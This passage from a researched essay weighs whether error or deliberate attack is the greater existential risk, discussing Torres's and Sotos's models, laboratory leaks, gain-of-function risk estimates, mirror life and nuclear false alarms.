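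In *Error and Terror*, an essay for IEET that builds on Rees, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that well-meaning people with powerful technology might be a greater threat than anyone who wanted to do harm. The essay is an unusually explicit statement of the strong claim.

### Torres's premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Technologies that could destroy humanity are becoming more powerful and easier to get, so a great many people may eventually have one.
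2. Anyone who has one could set it off by mistake.
3. Few people would set it off on purpose.
4. Small chances add up across people, so even a very careful population will probably include somebody who slips.

Torres adds that anyone who might attack might also make a mistake, since a terrorist can accidentally drop a flask. There are therefore always at least as many people who could cause a catastrophe by mistake as people who would cause one deliberately. The fourth premise comes from Rees, who imagined "millions of independent fingers" on the button of a doomsday machine and said that one irrational act, or even one error, could kill everyone.

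The first three premises are empirical. The evidence on the spread of technology is mixed. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) report in *Existential Terrorism* that a fairly small company synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2017. They also report that students now enter competitions with genetic engineering that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have done several years earlier. But they cite experts who think that stubborn technical obstacles remain, partly because nobody fully understands how genes affect one another.

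Accident records can help test the second premise, although no accident has come close to killing everyone. The third premise is harder to check because researchers have described people who might want to destroy the world in some detail but have hardly tried to count them. Torres mentions hundreds of thousands of terrorists and about 296 million sociopaths (4% of the world population at the time), but very few people in either group would want everyone dead.

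The fourth premise is mathematics, except that it treats people's mistakes as independent of one another. Whether they are is another empirical question.

### Two examples and their arithmetic

Suppose that N people each have a chance p of destroying the world by mistake in a given period. One person avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p. If the mistakes are independent, all N people avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them destroys the world is:

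P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the chance of disaster depends almost entirely on N × p, the number of mistakes you would expect if the world could survive each one. The chance is about 1% if N × p is 0.01, 63% if it is 1, and over 99% if it is 5.

In Torres's first example, ten billion people each have a doomsday button on their phone. Nobody wants to press it, but each person has a 0.000001% chance, or one in a hundred million, of pressing it by accident. Torres gives no period for this figure, but the question was whether such a world would last the century. The expected number of accidental presses is 100, so the chance of survival is e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44, and Torres is right that doom is all but guaranteed. For the risk to fall to 1%, each person's chance would have to be about one in a trillion.

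In the second example, only 500 of the ten billion have the button, and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of doom is about 99.3%, and Torres's figure of 99% is again right. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) uses the same example.

Torres calls a 1% chance per decade "incredibly small", and it does amount to only one slip per person in a thousand years. But it is a million times the chance in the first example. The risk of doom also depends heavily on this figure, falling to 39% at 0.1% per decade and to about 5% at 0.01%.

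### Putting the attackers back

Torres leaves malice out of both examples, stipulating that nobody in the first world wants to destroy it and that everyone in the second is morally good. The arithmetic shows that good intentions would not save a world full of doomsday buttons. This is useful, particularly for anyone who hopes to make people safer by making them kinder. But because neither example includes attackers, the arithmetic doesn't show that error is a greater danger than attack.

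For that, error has to win on numbers and probabilities together:

N(error) × p(error) > N(attack) × p(attack)

Error is not necessarily a greater danger than attack just because more people might err. Suppose ten billion careless people each have a one in a trillion chance per year of ending the world by accident. Together they pose a risk of about 1% per year. A thousand malicious people, each with a one in 100,000 chance per year of ending it on purpose, would pose the same total risk, because each would be ten million times as dangerous as a careless person, which offsets being outnumbered ten million to one.

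A difference that large is not absurd, since people are much more likely to do something they are trying to do than something they are trying to avoid. Someone who wants to burn down a house is far more likely to do it this year than someone who owns matches. Yet accidents cause most house fires, because arsonists are rare and nearly everyone has something that can start a fire. The condition may therefore hold in some cases and not in others.

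If Torres's examples include attackers, attack is clearly the greater danger in the first and error in the second. Suppose that one person in ten million would press the button on purpose. In the first example, that makes a thousand people, who would presumably press it the day they got it, while accidents would happen about once a year. In the second, if the 500 people are a random sample, there is only a 0.005% chance that even one of them is malicious, whereas we would expect five accidents per decade.

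If the owners are a random sample of the population, giving out a thousand times as many buttons multiplies both the number in careless hands and the number in malicious hands by a thousand. The total danger rises, but the ranking of error and attack stays the same. That ranking depends on how often an ordinary owner slips compared with how often an owner turns out to be a willing destroyer. So the spread of technology, which is central to Torres's argument, is a reason to fear both error and attack, much as it is in Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis.

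### Objections about aim, safeguards and chance

The harm a real technology does depends on how it is used, and an attacker can look for the most harmful use. A laboratory accident releases whatever is in the flask, which is usually something mild, but somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible can choose the most lethal germ available and release it in several airports at once.

Defenders of the strong claim can reply that most attackers don't want the worst possible outcome. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it had no use for a method that would make the planet uninhabitable. Accidents can also involve the most dangerous germs, because some laboratories study them for that very danger. But the reply doesn't apply to the rare attacker who wants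 everybody dead.

Attackers can also ignore safeguards, as Bostrom had argued about nanotechnology, and some might attack the safeguards themselves. In an example from Kallenborn and Ackerman, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a terrorist sympathiser inside NASA sabotages the mission to deflect it. The sabotage could cause human extinction without directly hurting anyone. It would take modest skill, but would work only if the asteroid was about to arrive and nobody had time to send another mission.

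An attacker usually has to complete many difficult steps in a row, and may fail at any of them. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled this for biological weapons. They assumed that there are many weak actors and very few powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. They found that if an event occurs, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

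As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a million amateurs each have a 10% chance of success at each step, and ten governments each have a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes by amateurs | Expected successes by governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.5 |

This also weakens the argument from error. An amateur can't accidentally release a germ he doesn't know how to make, so as long as making one takes many difficult steps, nearly all of Torres's ten billion people have almost no chance of causing such an accident. Well-meaning hobbyists become a serious danger only when the germ is easy to make, and by then malicious hobbyists can easily make it too.

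Deterrence is a better argument for the strong claim. The threat of retaliation can deter a state from attacking, but it can't prevent an accident. Torres points out that most attackers also have goals that require people to go on living. The Irish Republican Army could not reclaim Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity, and a nuclear winter would make it harder for North Korea's leaders to control the territory they wanted. Deterrence and these goals reduce the number of attackers, but neither would stop the worst ones, who want to die along with everyone else.

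Careful design protects better against error than against attack. If each of Torres's 500 people had to make two separate mistakes to set off the button, each with a 1% chance per decade, the chance per person would fall to 0.01%, and the risk of doom per decade would fall from 99% to about 5%. Someone who wanted to end the world would do both things on purpose. Torres agrees that engineers might build in such safeguards but warns that this may be harder than it seems. Wiener had pointed out that designers can only guard against failures they foresee. Home laboratories may also lack these safeguards.

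It is also unclear whether more intelligent people would make fewer mistakes. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres cited studies linking general intelligence with fewer accidents and suggested that enhancing intelligence might reduce error. A few months earlier, in *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres had argued that intelligence has no strong connection with avoiding error, because humans are the most intelligent animals but caused climate change. Both could be true if more intelligent people are less likely to have an accident with a given machine but also build more dangerous machines.

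The assumption that mistakes are independent is probably wrong too. People buy the same equipment, follow the same manuals and learn from one another's near misses. If p stays the same, correlated mistakes lower the chance that at least one occurs. In the extreme case, where either all 500 people press the button in a given decade or none do, the risk is 1% instead of 99%. But a shared flaw can also raise p for everybody, or disable two safeguards meant to back each other up. Attackers are not independent either, because they read the same manifestos and copy one another. Dropping the assumption makes Torres's percentages much less certain without clearly favouring error or attack.

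### When an attack goes further than planned

Torres also describes cases in which terror leads to error. A state might launch nuclear missiles to gain power and misjudge how many it could use without causing a nuclear winter that kills everyone. A doomsday cult might accidentally release a germ while preparing for its planned attack. Torres treats both as existential errors because nobody meant to cause extinction in that way or at that moment.

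The missile launch is an attack if the test is whether the person who started the catastrophe meant to do harm. The cult is harder to classify, because the release was an accident but the germ existed only because the cult wanted to kill people. Counting both as error hides the most obvious way to prevent them, which is to stop the state or the cult.

Attackers can also exploit other people's mistakes. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider terrorists who feed false signals into a missile warning system so that a government mistakenly believes it is under attack and fires.

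### People who might want everyone dead

Torres spent much of the following years on people who might cause a catastrophe deliberately, whom the argument from error had set aside. In *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres (2016) had already called for a separate field to study them, because each kind of person might require different precautions. Torres's test was whether someone would press a doomsday button if they had one. To cause extinction on purpose, a person must be willing to die and must want everyone else to die too, which rules out most terrorists and nearly all governments.

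*Agential Risks* and two papers from 2018, which FJehn (2026) summarises in *Who shapes global risk?*, leave roughly these human candidates:

- Apocalyptic believers, who think the world must end before a better one can begin. James Ellison, who led an American militia, hoped that a race war would bring about the Second Coming of Christ.
- Some negative utilitarians, who hold the view that had worried Leslie, that only reducing suffering matters. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that it seems to require killing everyone.
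- Radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without people. The Gaia Liberation Front favoured a disease that would infect only humans, because nuclear war would harm other species.
- People with a private grudge. Eric Harris, one of the killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind.

Torres adds superintelligent machines and hostile aliens, for which there are no historical examples.

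People on different parts of the list would choose different weapons. Torres suggests that a negative utilitarian would want something likely to kill everybody, such as self-replicating nanobots, because a weapon that left injured survivors would increase suffering. Someone like Theodore Kaczynski, who wanted to end industrial civilisation but not the species, might prefer germs or nuclear weapons. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore sorts such people by aim: to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. Only the last requires wanting everyone dead. A permanent collapse of civilisation is also an existential catastrophe, so there are more possible attackers than the doomsday button test suggests.

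People disagree about how many of them are serious. In 2016 Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, may not have wanted this. FJehn cites interviews by the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who concluded that members expected to survive an apocalypse caused by others and then hold power in Japan.

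Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They find it reassuring that an attack on that scale would currently be much harder for an individual than for a group. A disturbed individual can have any motive, but the members of a group generally have to share one, and very few ideologies could persuade several competent people to help kill everybody. They judge that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

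*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a forum post, argues instead that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the technology, and that biological attacks have been rare mainly because the technology was too hard to use. The historical record can't easily settle this, because attacks would be rare whether people lacked the means or the motive.

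If an attack now requires a group, easier technology would increase the danger of attack relative to that of error. Careless people would have more chances to make mistakes, but lone attackers would also no longer need accomplices. The first premise of the argument from error would then support the view that attack is the greater danger.

By 2018 Torres was putting less weight on the ranking of error above attack. In *Facing disaster*, Torres (2018) named the spread of destructive power through society as one of three great challenges, along with environmental damage and misaligned superintelligent machines. In the podcast *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*, Torres made a case for mass surveillance. Surveillance suits attack better than error, because a plot takes time and leaves traces, while someone watching a careful biologist may see nothing wrong before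 an accident happens.

### Sotos on how long a civilisation can last

The physician John Sotos used nearly the same arithmetic to ask how long a civilisation survives once many individuals can destroy it. He was interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere although the universe seems to have plenty of room for it. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had suggested that every species that reaches space soon learns to engineer its own biology, and that one of its members then designs a germ that kills the whole species.

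Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) turned this idea into a model with two parameters. Call E the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P the chance per year that any one of them does so. The length of time that a civilisation lasts, L, is then limited by:

L < 1 / (E × P)

The formula follows from the same reasoning as Torres's. The chance that a civilisation survives one year is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that it survives t years is (1 − P)^(E × t). The latter falls to one half after roughly 0.69 / (E × P) years, so the median survival time is shorter than the limit. If 10,000 people each had a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation, E × P would be 0.01, the limit would be 100 years and the median would be about 69.

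Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate the biological parameter. Even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave, he got a median survival time for human civilisation of decades to centuries. The number of surviving civilisations halves with each median survival time, so after 80 of these periods only about one in 10^24 would remain. If the median were 100 years, that would take 8,000 years, a very short time in the history of a galaxy, so the model could explain why we have found no other civilisations.

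Sotos calls his second parameter, P, psychosociological, which emphasises what people are inclined to do. Read that way, his model shows that a few malicious people could be enough to end a civilisation, just as Torres's examples show that many careless people could be. But the algebra works equally well if P is the chance of a mistake, so the model does not establish whether malice or error is the more likely cause.

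The gloomy forecast also depends on E × P staying high for as long as the civilisation lasts. Estimating E from a database of publications can easily exaggerate it, because writing papers about genetics takes far less ability than ending the world. People may also respond to the danger by improving vaccines, tightening controls or reducing grievances. If the risk began at 0.5% per year and halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 37%, whereas at a constant 0.5% it would be zero.

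## Laboratory leaks, nuclear false alarms and attacks: the record to 2026

To decide whether error is a greater danger than attack, we need to know how often each happens. The records for biology and nuclear weapons are long enough to give some idea.

### Counting accidents and attacks in biology

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, listed 71 incidents in which people released dangerous germs or exposed someone to them. They included only germs that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and left out infections that hospital staff caught from patients. Their sources were earlier lists, books, news stories and US government records, many of which campaigners had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They call their search non-systematic and their count a lower bound.

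Only six entries in the table are deliberate acts. Two are terrorist attacks with anthrax, in Tokyo in 1993 and through the US post in 2001. The other four are allegations that the governments of Rhodesia and South Africa carried out attacks in the late 1970s and that Iraq and North Korea tested germs on people. Nearly all the rest are accidents, which outnumber deliberate acts by about ten to one.

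The deaths are much more evenly divided. Leaving out the influenza of 1977, the accidents in the table killed about 110 people and the deliberate acts about 87. But all but five of the deliberate deaths come from an anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia whose cause some researchers still dispute. The accident total also depends heavily on whether a single outbreak is counted. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, describe a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, that infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. The virus matched one that a local laboratory used in its diagnostic tests, and many investigators think it escaped from there. The list of 71 omits this outbreak, and adding it would nearly quadruple the accidental deaths.

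Laboratories have good reasons to keep quiet about accidents. An anonymous survey in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012 found between 74 and 95 laboratory infections that had not been publicly reported, compared with three that had. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 928 reports from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures, in a country where the law requires laboratories to report incidents. Attackers also hide their failures. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that laboratory accidents are the most common kind of incident, but think they are far less likely to be the most worrying.

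### Sverdlovsk and the influenza of 1977

In April 1979, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The plant was producing anthrax for weapons, and it ran for several hours without the filter while spores drifted over the neighbourhood. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths, but witnesses spoke of about 105. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Boris Yeltsin admitted what had happened 13 years later, according to Dhawan and colleagues.

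The leak that infected people in Sverdlovsk with anthrax was an accident, but the plant had anthrax only because the Soviet government was preparing to kill people with it. Better filters would have prevented the leak, and so would obeying the treaty against biological weapons that the Soviet Union had signed.

The influenza of 1977 spread much further. It appeared in north-eastern China in May and went round the world, mostly infecting people in their mid-twenties or younger. At the US Air Force Academy, 76% of the cadets fell ill within nine days. Older people had already been exposed to the virus, because it was almost identical to strains that circulated around 1950. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, found only four differences among the 566 amino acids of one of its main proteins. Influenza normally changes quickly, so the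 virus had probably been kept in a freezer for those 27 years.

How it got out is still in dispute. Rozo and Gronvall considered three explanations:

- **Deliberate release.** The Soviet Union had a huge weapons programme, and influenza can disable young soldiers. But experts do not think the programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon.
- **A laboratory accident.** The virus had clearly been in human hands. But nearly identical strains turned up almost simultaneously in three parts of China, which a single leak does not easily explain.
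- **A vaccine trial.** An outbreak of swine flu at an American army base in 1976 had revived interest in vaccines against this type of influenza. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at high temperatures, a common sign that someone has been weakening a virus for a vaccine. A leading Chinese virologist also told a colleague privately that the virus came from trials in which researchers had exposed several thousand recruits to live virus.

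They judged vaccine research the most likely source and concluded that probably no laboratory accident had yet caused a global epidemic. Dhawan and colleagues call the event an accidental release during laboratory activities, but also consider an imperfectly weakened vaccine a plausible explanation.

The disagreement matters for laboratory safety, because stronger containment would not stop a virus that researchers gave to recruits on purpose. It matters much less for the strong claim that unintended consequences are more dangerous than attack, because nobody wanted an epidemic, whether the virus came from a laboratory accident or a faulty vaccine. The most widespread event on Manheim and Lewis's list was therefore almost certainly unintended, though it was also unusually mild.

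The origin of Covid-19 remains disputed, and governments have officially counted about seven million deaths from it. If the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, that accident killed far more people than all known biological attacks since 1975 combined.

Mistakes can also help attackers, as Bostrom noted of the published mousepox result, though that experiment itself harmed no people.

### Limited means or limited will?

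Before its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack the city with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It also tried to obtain Ebola. According to Manheim and Lewis, the cult had more money than all but the most successful terrorist groups, and hardly anybody was trying to stop it. The biological attacks still failed, and outsiders learned of them only when they investigated the nerve gas attack.

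In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a researcher at a US biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, he took the anthrax from his workplace and had learned to grow it as part of his job.

The two cases suggest that lack of skill and material has stopped terrorists more than lack of will. Aum wanted to kill large numbers of people but failed to do so with germs, while a man who already had the means needed no organisation. Manheim and Lewis add that many other groups have tried to use germs, but none has succeeded with a highly dangerous one. If skill and material have been the main obstacles, the small number of attacks so far is a poor guide to a future in which attacks are easier to carry out.

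The Soviet Union could have caused an epidemic but, as far as anyone knows, never did so on purpose. Fear of retaliation, fear of infecting its own people or the general disgust at biological weapons may have restrained it. Rhodesia's government had less to lose because it was fighting for survival.

People who work with dangerous germs every day have the means to attack with them, so their record is some evidence of how often people with the means also have the will. Between 2004 and 2010, about 10,000 people a year had access to the most closely regulated germs in the United States, and laboratories reported 11 infections, or about one a year for every 6,400 people. Assuming the number with access was the same throughout 2001 to 2025, the one known attacker works out to one a year for every 250,000 people. By this rough count, each person with access was about 40 times as likely to have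 an accidental infection as to carry out an attack. However, one attacker is a very small sample, and an infected worker usually infects nobody else.

### Why small accidents say little about extinction

Most laboratory accidents end with one worker taking antibiotics. For an accident to end humanity, the germ would have to infect someone, spread to other people, escape local control, reach every inhabited place and leave too few survivors to rebuild. Many of the germs on Manheim and Lewis's list, such as those that cause anthrax, brucellosis and Q fever, rarely or never pass from one person to another, so accidents with them usually stop at the first step. We could learn a lot about glove and needle safety from a thousand more of these accidents, but almost nothing about whether a germ could reach every inhabited place or leave too few people to rebuild.

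The record is also limited to germs that people have already handled. Most of them came from nature, and humanity has survived them. Extinction would probably require a new germ, and nobody has an accident rate for those. So the ten-to-one ratio of accidents to deliberate acts doesn't necessarily apply to extinction, and the absence of a huge accident so far is weak evidence that a new germ would be safe.

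### The dispute over altered influenza

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals. The natural virus had killed many of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a second laboratory reached a similar result, and that an American advisory board recommended against publishing either paper. People call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a germ an ability it did not have. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of it.

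Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simulations gave a 5% to 60% chance that a worker infected with contagious influenza would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

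They then multiplied the world population of seven billion by the share that past pandemics had infected, 24% to 38%, and by a death rate of 1% to 60%. In an erratum, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) put the resulting death toll at 20 million to 1.6 billion. That averages 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year, although nearly all such years would have none.

They noted that the risk estimate could be too high, because the laboratories that do this work may be safer than average and a virus that spreads among animals may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look too low.

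At a symposium that December, Fouchier said he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". The next month he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier 2015). None of the four infections had involved a virus, so he started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He assumed that his laboratory's sealed cabinets and training made infection ten times less likely, and he reduced the rate again for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He then cut the chance of onward spread by a factor of about 20,000, because an infected worker would shed less virus and go into quarantine. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond a worker in his laboratory far less often than once in 33 billion years.

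Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not fit a particular one. But multiplying the safeguards' failure rates, as he did, is valid only if they fail independently, and several of them depend on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. Workers cannot take a drug or enter quarantine after an exposure they don't know about, and Manheim and Lewis cite a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. They also report that in 2004 and 2005 a company preparing test kits mistakenly sent the 1957 pandemic influenza strain to thousands of laboratories worldwide. Nobody was infected, but an error like that could defeat nearly every safeguard on Fouchier's list. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed calculations applies here. If there is even a one in a million chance per year that such a mistake leads to an escape, Fouchier's figure of 33 billion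 years is irrelevant.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced more moderate figures in its risk assessment for the US government. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation used them in *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2016) to calculate a 1.8 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic if ten laboratories worked on contagious bird flu for ten years.

| Source | Event | Chance per laboratory-year |
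|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Pandemic | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, from Gryphon's figures | Pandemic | about 1 in 5.6 million |
| Fouchier, for his own laboratory | Any spread beyond the infected worker | under 1 in 33 billion |

The highest figure is more than 30 million times the lowest. Figures this far apart give a government little help in deciding whether to allow the research, though it should ask which assumptions account for the gap. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, the Trump administration has moved to block federal funding for such research.

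### Comparing a leak with a theft

Inglesby and Relman (2016), in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately*, complained that deliberate misuse had received little attention in the dispute over gain-of-function research. The Gryphon assessment, whose results Casagrande (2016) presented in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, did compare misuse with laboratory accidents.

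Casagrande found that most accidents with even the most contagious influenza viruses cause no local outbreak, partly because laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them. These safeguards don't cover a member of the public whom someone secretly infects with a stolen virus, so each such attack is much more likely than an accident to start an outbreak. How the first person caught the virus has little effect on an outbreak once it has begun.

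The assessment therefore estimated how often an attack would have to happen to be as dangerous as all the accidents. The answer was once every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande thought thefts and similar acts had been frequent enough that security deserved as much attention as safety.

This is much better evidence than a count of incidents because it accounts for what each incident might cause. It gives the strong claim little support in this field, since even very rare attacks could be as dangerous as accidents. But it covers theft from laboratories that study influenza and coronaviruses, and leaves out attackers who make a germ elsewhere. It also depends on the accident estimates, which vary enormously. If accidents are more dangerous than Gryphon thought, attacks would have to be more frequent to match them.

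### Renouncing mirror life

According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, 38 scientists warned in December 2024 of the dangers of mirror bacteria, which do not currently exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would build its proteins from right-handed amino acids and use left-handed sugars.

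Living things recognise one another's molecules largely by shape, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It would find fewer usable nutrients, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might still thrive outside the laboratory.

They published the warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the dangers. They estimated that the technology was at least a decade away. They did not ask anyone to give up individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs.

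By late 2026 nobody had made a mirror organism. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) of the research organisation RAND estimates that one could be made in 10 to 30 years. Another RAND report proposes a strategy to prevent this. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the first successful experiment might also be the point when containment becomes impossible, so the usual practice of regulating only after problems appear would fail. The strategy calls for openness and early cooperation with China, because secrecy could start a race to create mirror life.

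*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that almost everyone agrees nobody should create mirror life, but adds that prevention is proving difficult. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is still no established way to decide which experiments to restrict, and the same techniques may be useful for making drugs or ordinary artificial cells. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the Russian-language site kz24.news, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning in 2026, and that experts discussed possible rules at a conference in Singapore in September.

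Some doubt remains about the danger. According to the same site, British government advisers noted that mirror molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody can settle this by experiment without making the organism. Biologists also cannot calculate how a new bacterium would fare in every environment and host, the way Teller and his colleagues could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the air.

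In 2000 Bill Joy proposed that people give up dangerous technologies before anybody built them. Mirror life is close to the easiest case for this proposal, because no army relies on it, no large industry sells it, and the people best able to build it are leading the opposition. Renunciation may be much harder where these conditions don't hold. It also makes it unnecessary to settle the dispute over error and attack, since an organism that nobody has made can't leak from a laboratory or be used as a weapon.

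### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear weapons have a different kind of record. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, so researchers study the occasions when somebody might have done so by mistake. These are some of the best known:

- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was apparently a bear.
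- **November 1979.** A training exercise fed into an American warning computer looked like a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing.
- **June 1980.** A faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles.
- **September 1983.** A new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.
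- **January 1995.** Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the warning reached President Yeltsin. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *New Paper* cites this as a sign that the danger outlasted the Cold War.

Petrov correctly judged that a machine's warning was false. That is some comfort, although he had only minutes and was partly guessing. His superiors might also have rejected the warning if he had passed it on, so it is not certain that he saved the world.

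Scott Sagan found the story of the bear, and many others, when he searched American military records for *The Limits of Safety*. His most troubling finding was that safety measures had caused danger. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling over its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion there might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Perrow's theory of system accidents predicts this sort of unexpected interaction.

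Sagan also found that the military learned less from these events than it could have, because officers sometimes protected their careers by hiding mistakes or blaming the most junior person involved. None of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion or a war. An optimist can credit the many layers of protection, but Sagan thought luck had played too large a part.

### Estimating the chance of war by mistake

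Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used this record to estimate the probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In such a war, leaders wrongly believe that they are already under attack and launch what they think is a counter-attack. The model excludes accidental or unauthorised launches, which happen without an order from the country's leaders, and deliberate first attacks, in which leaders who understand the situation choose to strike.

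It follows the steps by which an alarm reaches a president. An indication from one kind of sensor, such as a satellite, leads to a first conference, and confirmation from another kind leads to a second. If the threat still looks real, officers brief the president, who decides whether to launch. There may be half an hour for all this, or almost no time if the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine.

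The number of inadvertent launches to expect each year is roughly:

rate of serious alarms × chance that an alarm reaches the president × chance that the president launches

The first figure is supported by data from 1977 to 1983, when the American system held between 43 and 255 first conferences a year. It held two second-level conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. The model also assumes that leaders are more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis, and that about one crisis occurs every 50 years, with a range of zero to three.

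The last figure is much harder to estimate, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the alarms that had led to no launch. After n such alarms, this method gives an average chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next one leads to a launch, so after four the chance would be one in six. Someone who believes that no sane president would launch on a computer warning alone will find this far too high, and four alarms without a launch cannot refute that belief.

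Their June 2013 preprint gave a median estimate of a 0.9% chance of inadvertent war per year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. On the assumption that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%.

We can check these figures roughly against history. At 7% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for the 50 years from 1975 to 2025 would be under 3%. At 0.9% it would be about 64%, and at 0.02% about 99%. The absence of such a war is therefore strong evidence against the top of the range but provides little evidence about the rest.

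The model also compares ordinary false alarms with those caused by nuclear terrorism, such as when a stolen bomb is mistaken for the first shot of a war. The median estimates were about 0.01 serious false alarms a year from ordinary faults and 0.0006 from terrorist attacks, so faults were about 17 times as common. This supports the strong claim, but only about how a mistaken war might start. Testing the claim properly would require a comparison with the chance that a government would deliberately strike first, which Barrett and colleagues did not estimate.

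### Is a war begun by mistake an accident?

A war launched on a false alarm is an accident by the convention of judging a catastrophe by how it began, but unlike a laboratory leak, it is also an act of deliberate killing. Better sensors and more time to check them would address the false belief, while fewer weapons or different plans for using them would address the readiness to kill millions of people within minutes. The story of the sorcerer's apprentice fits this case less well, because his broom was meant for the harmless task of carrying water.

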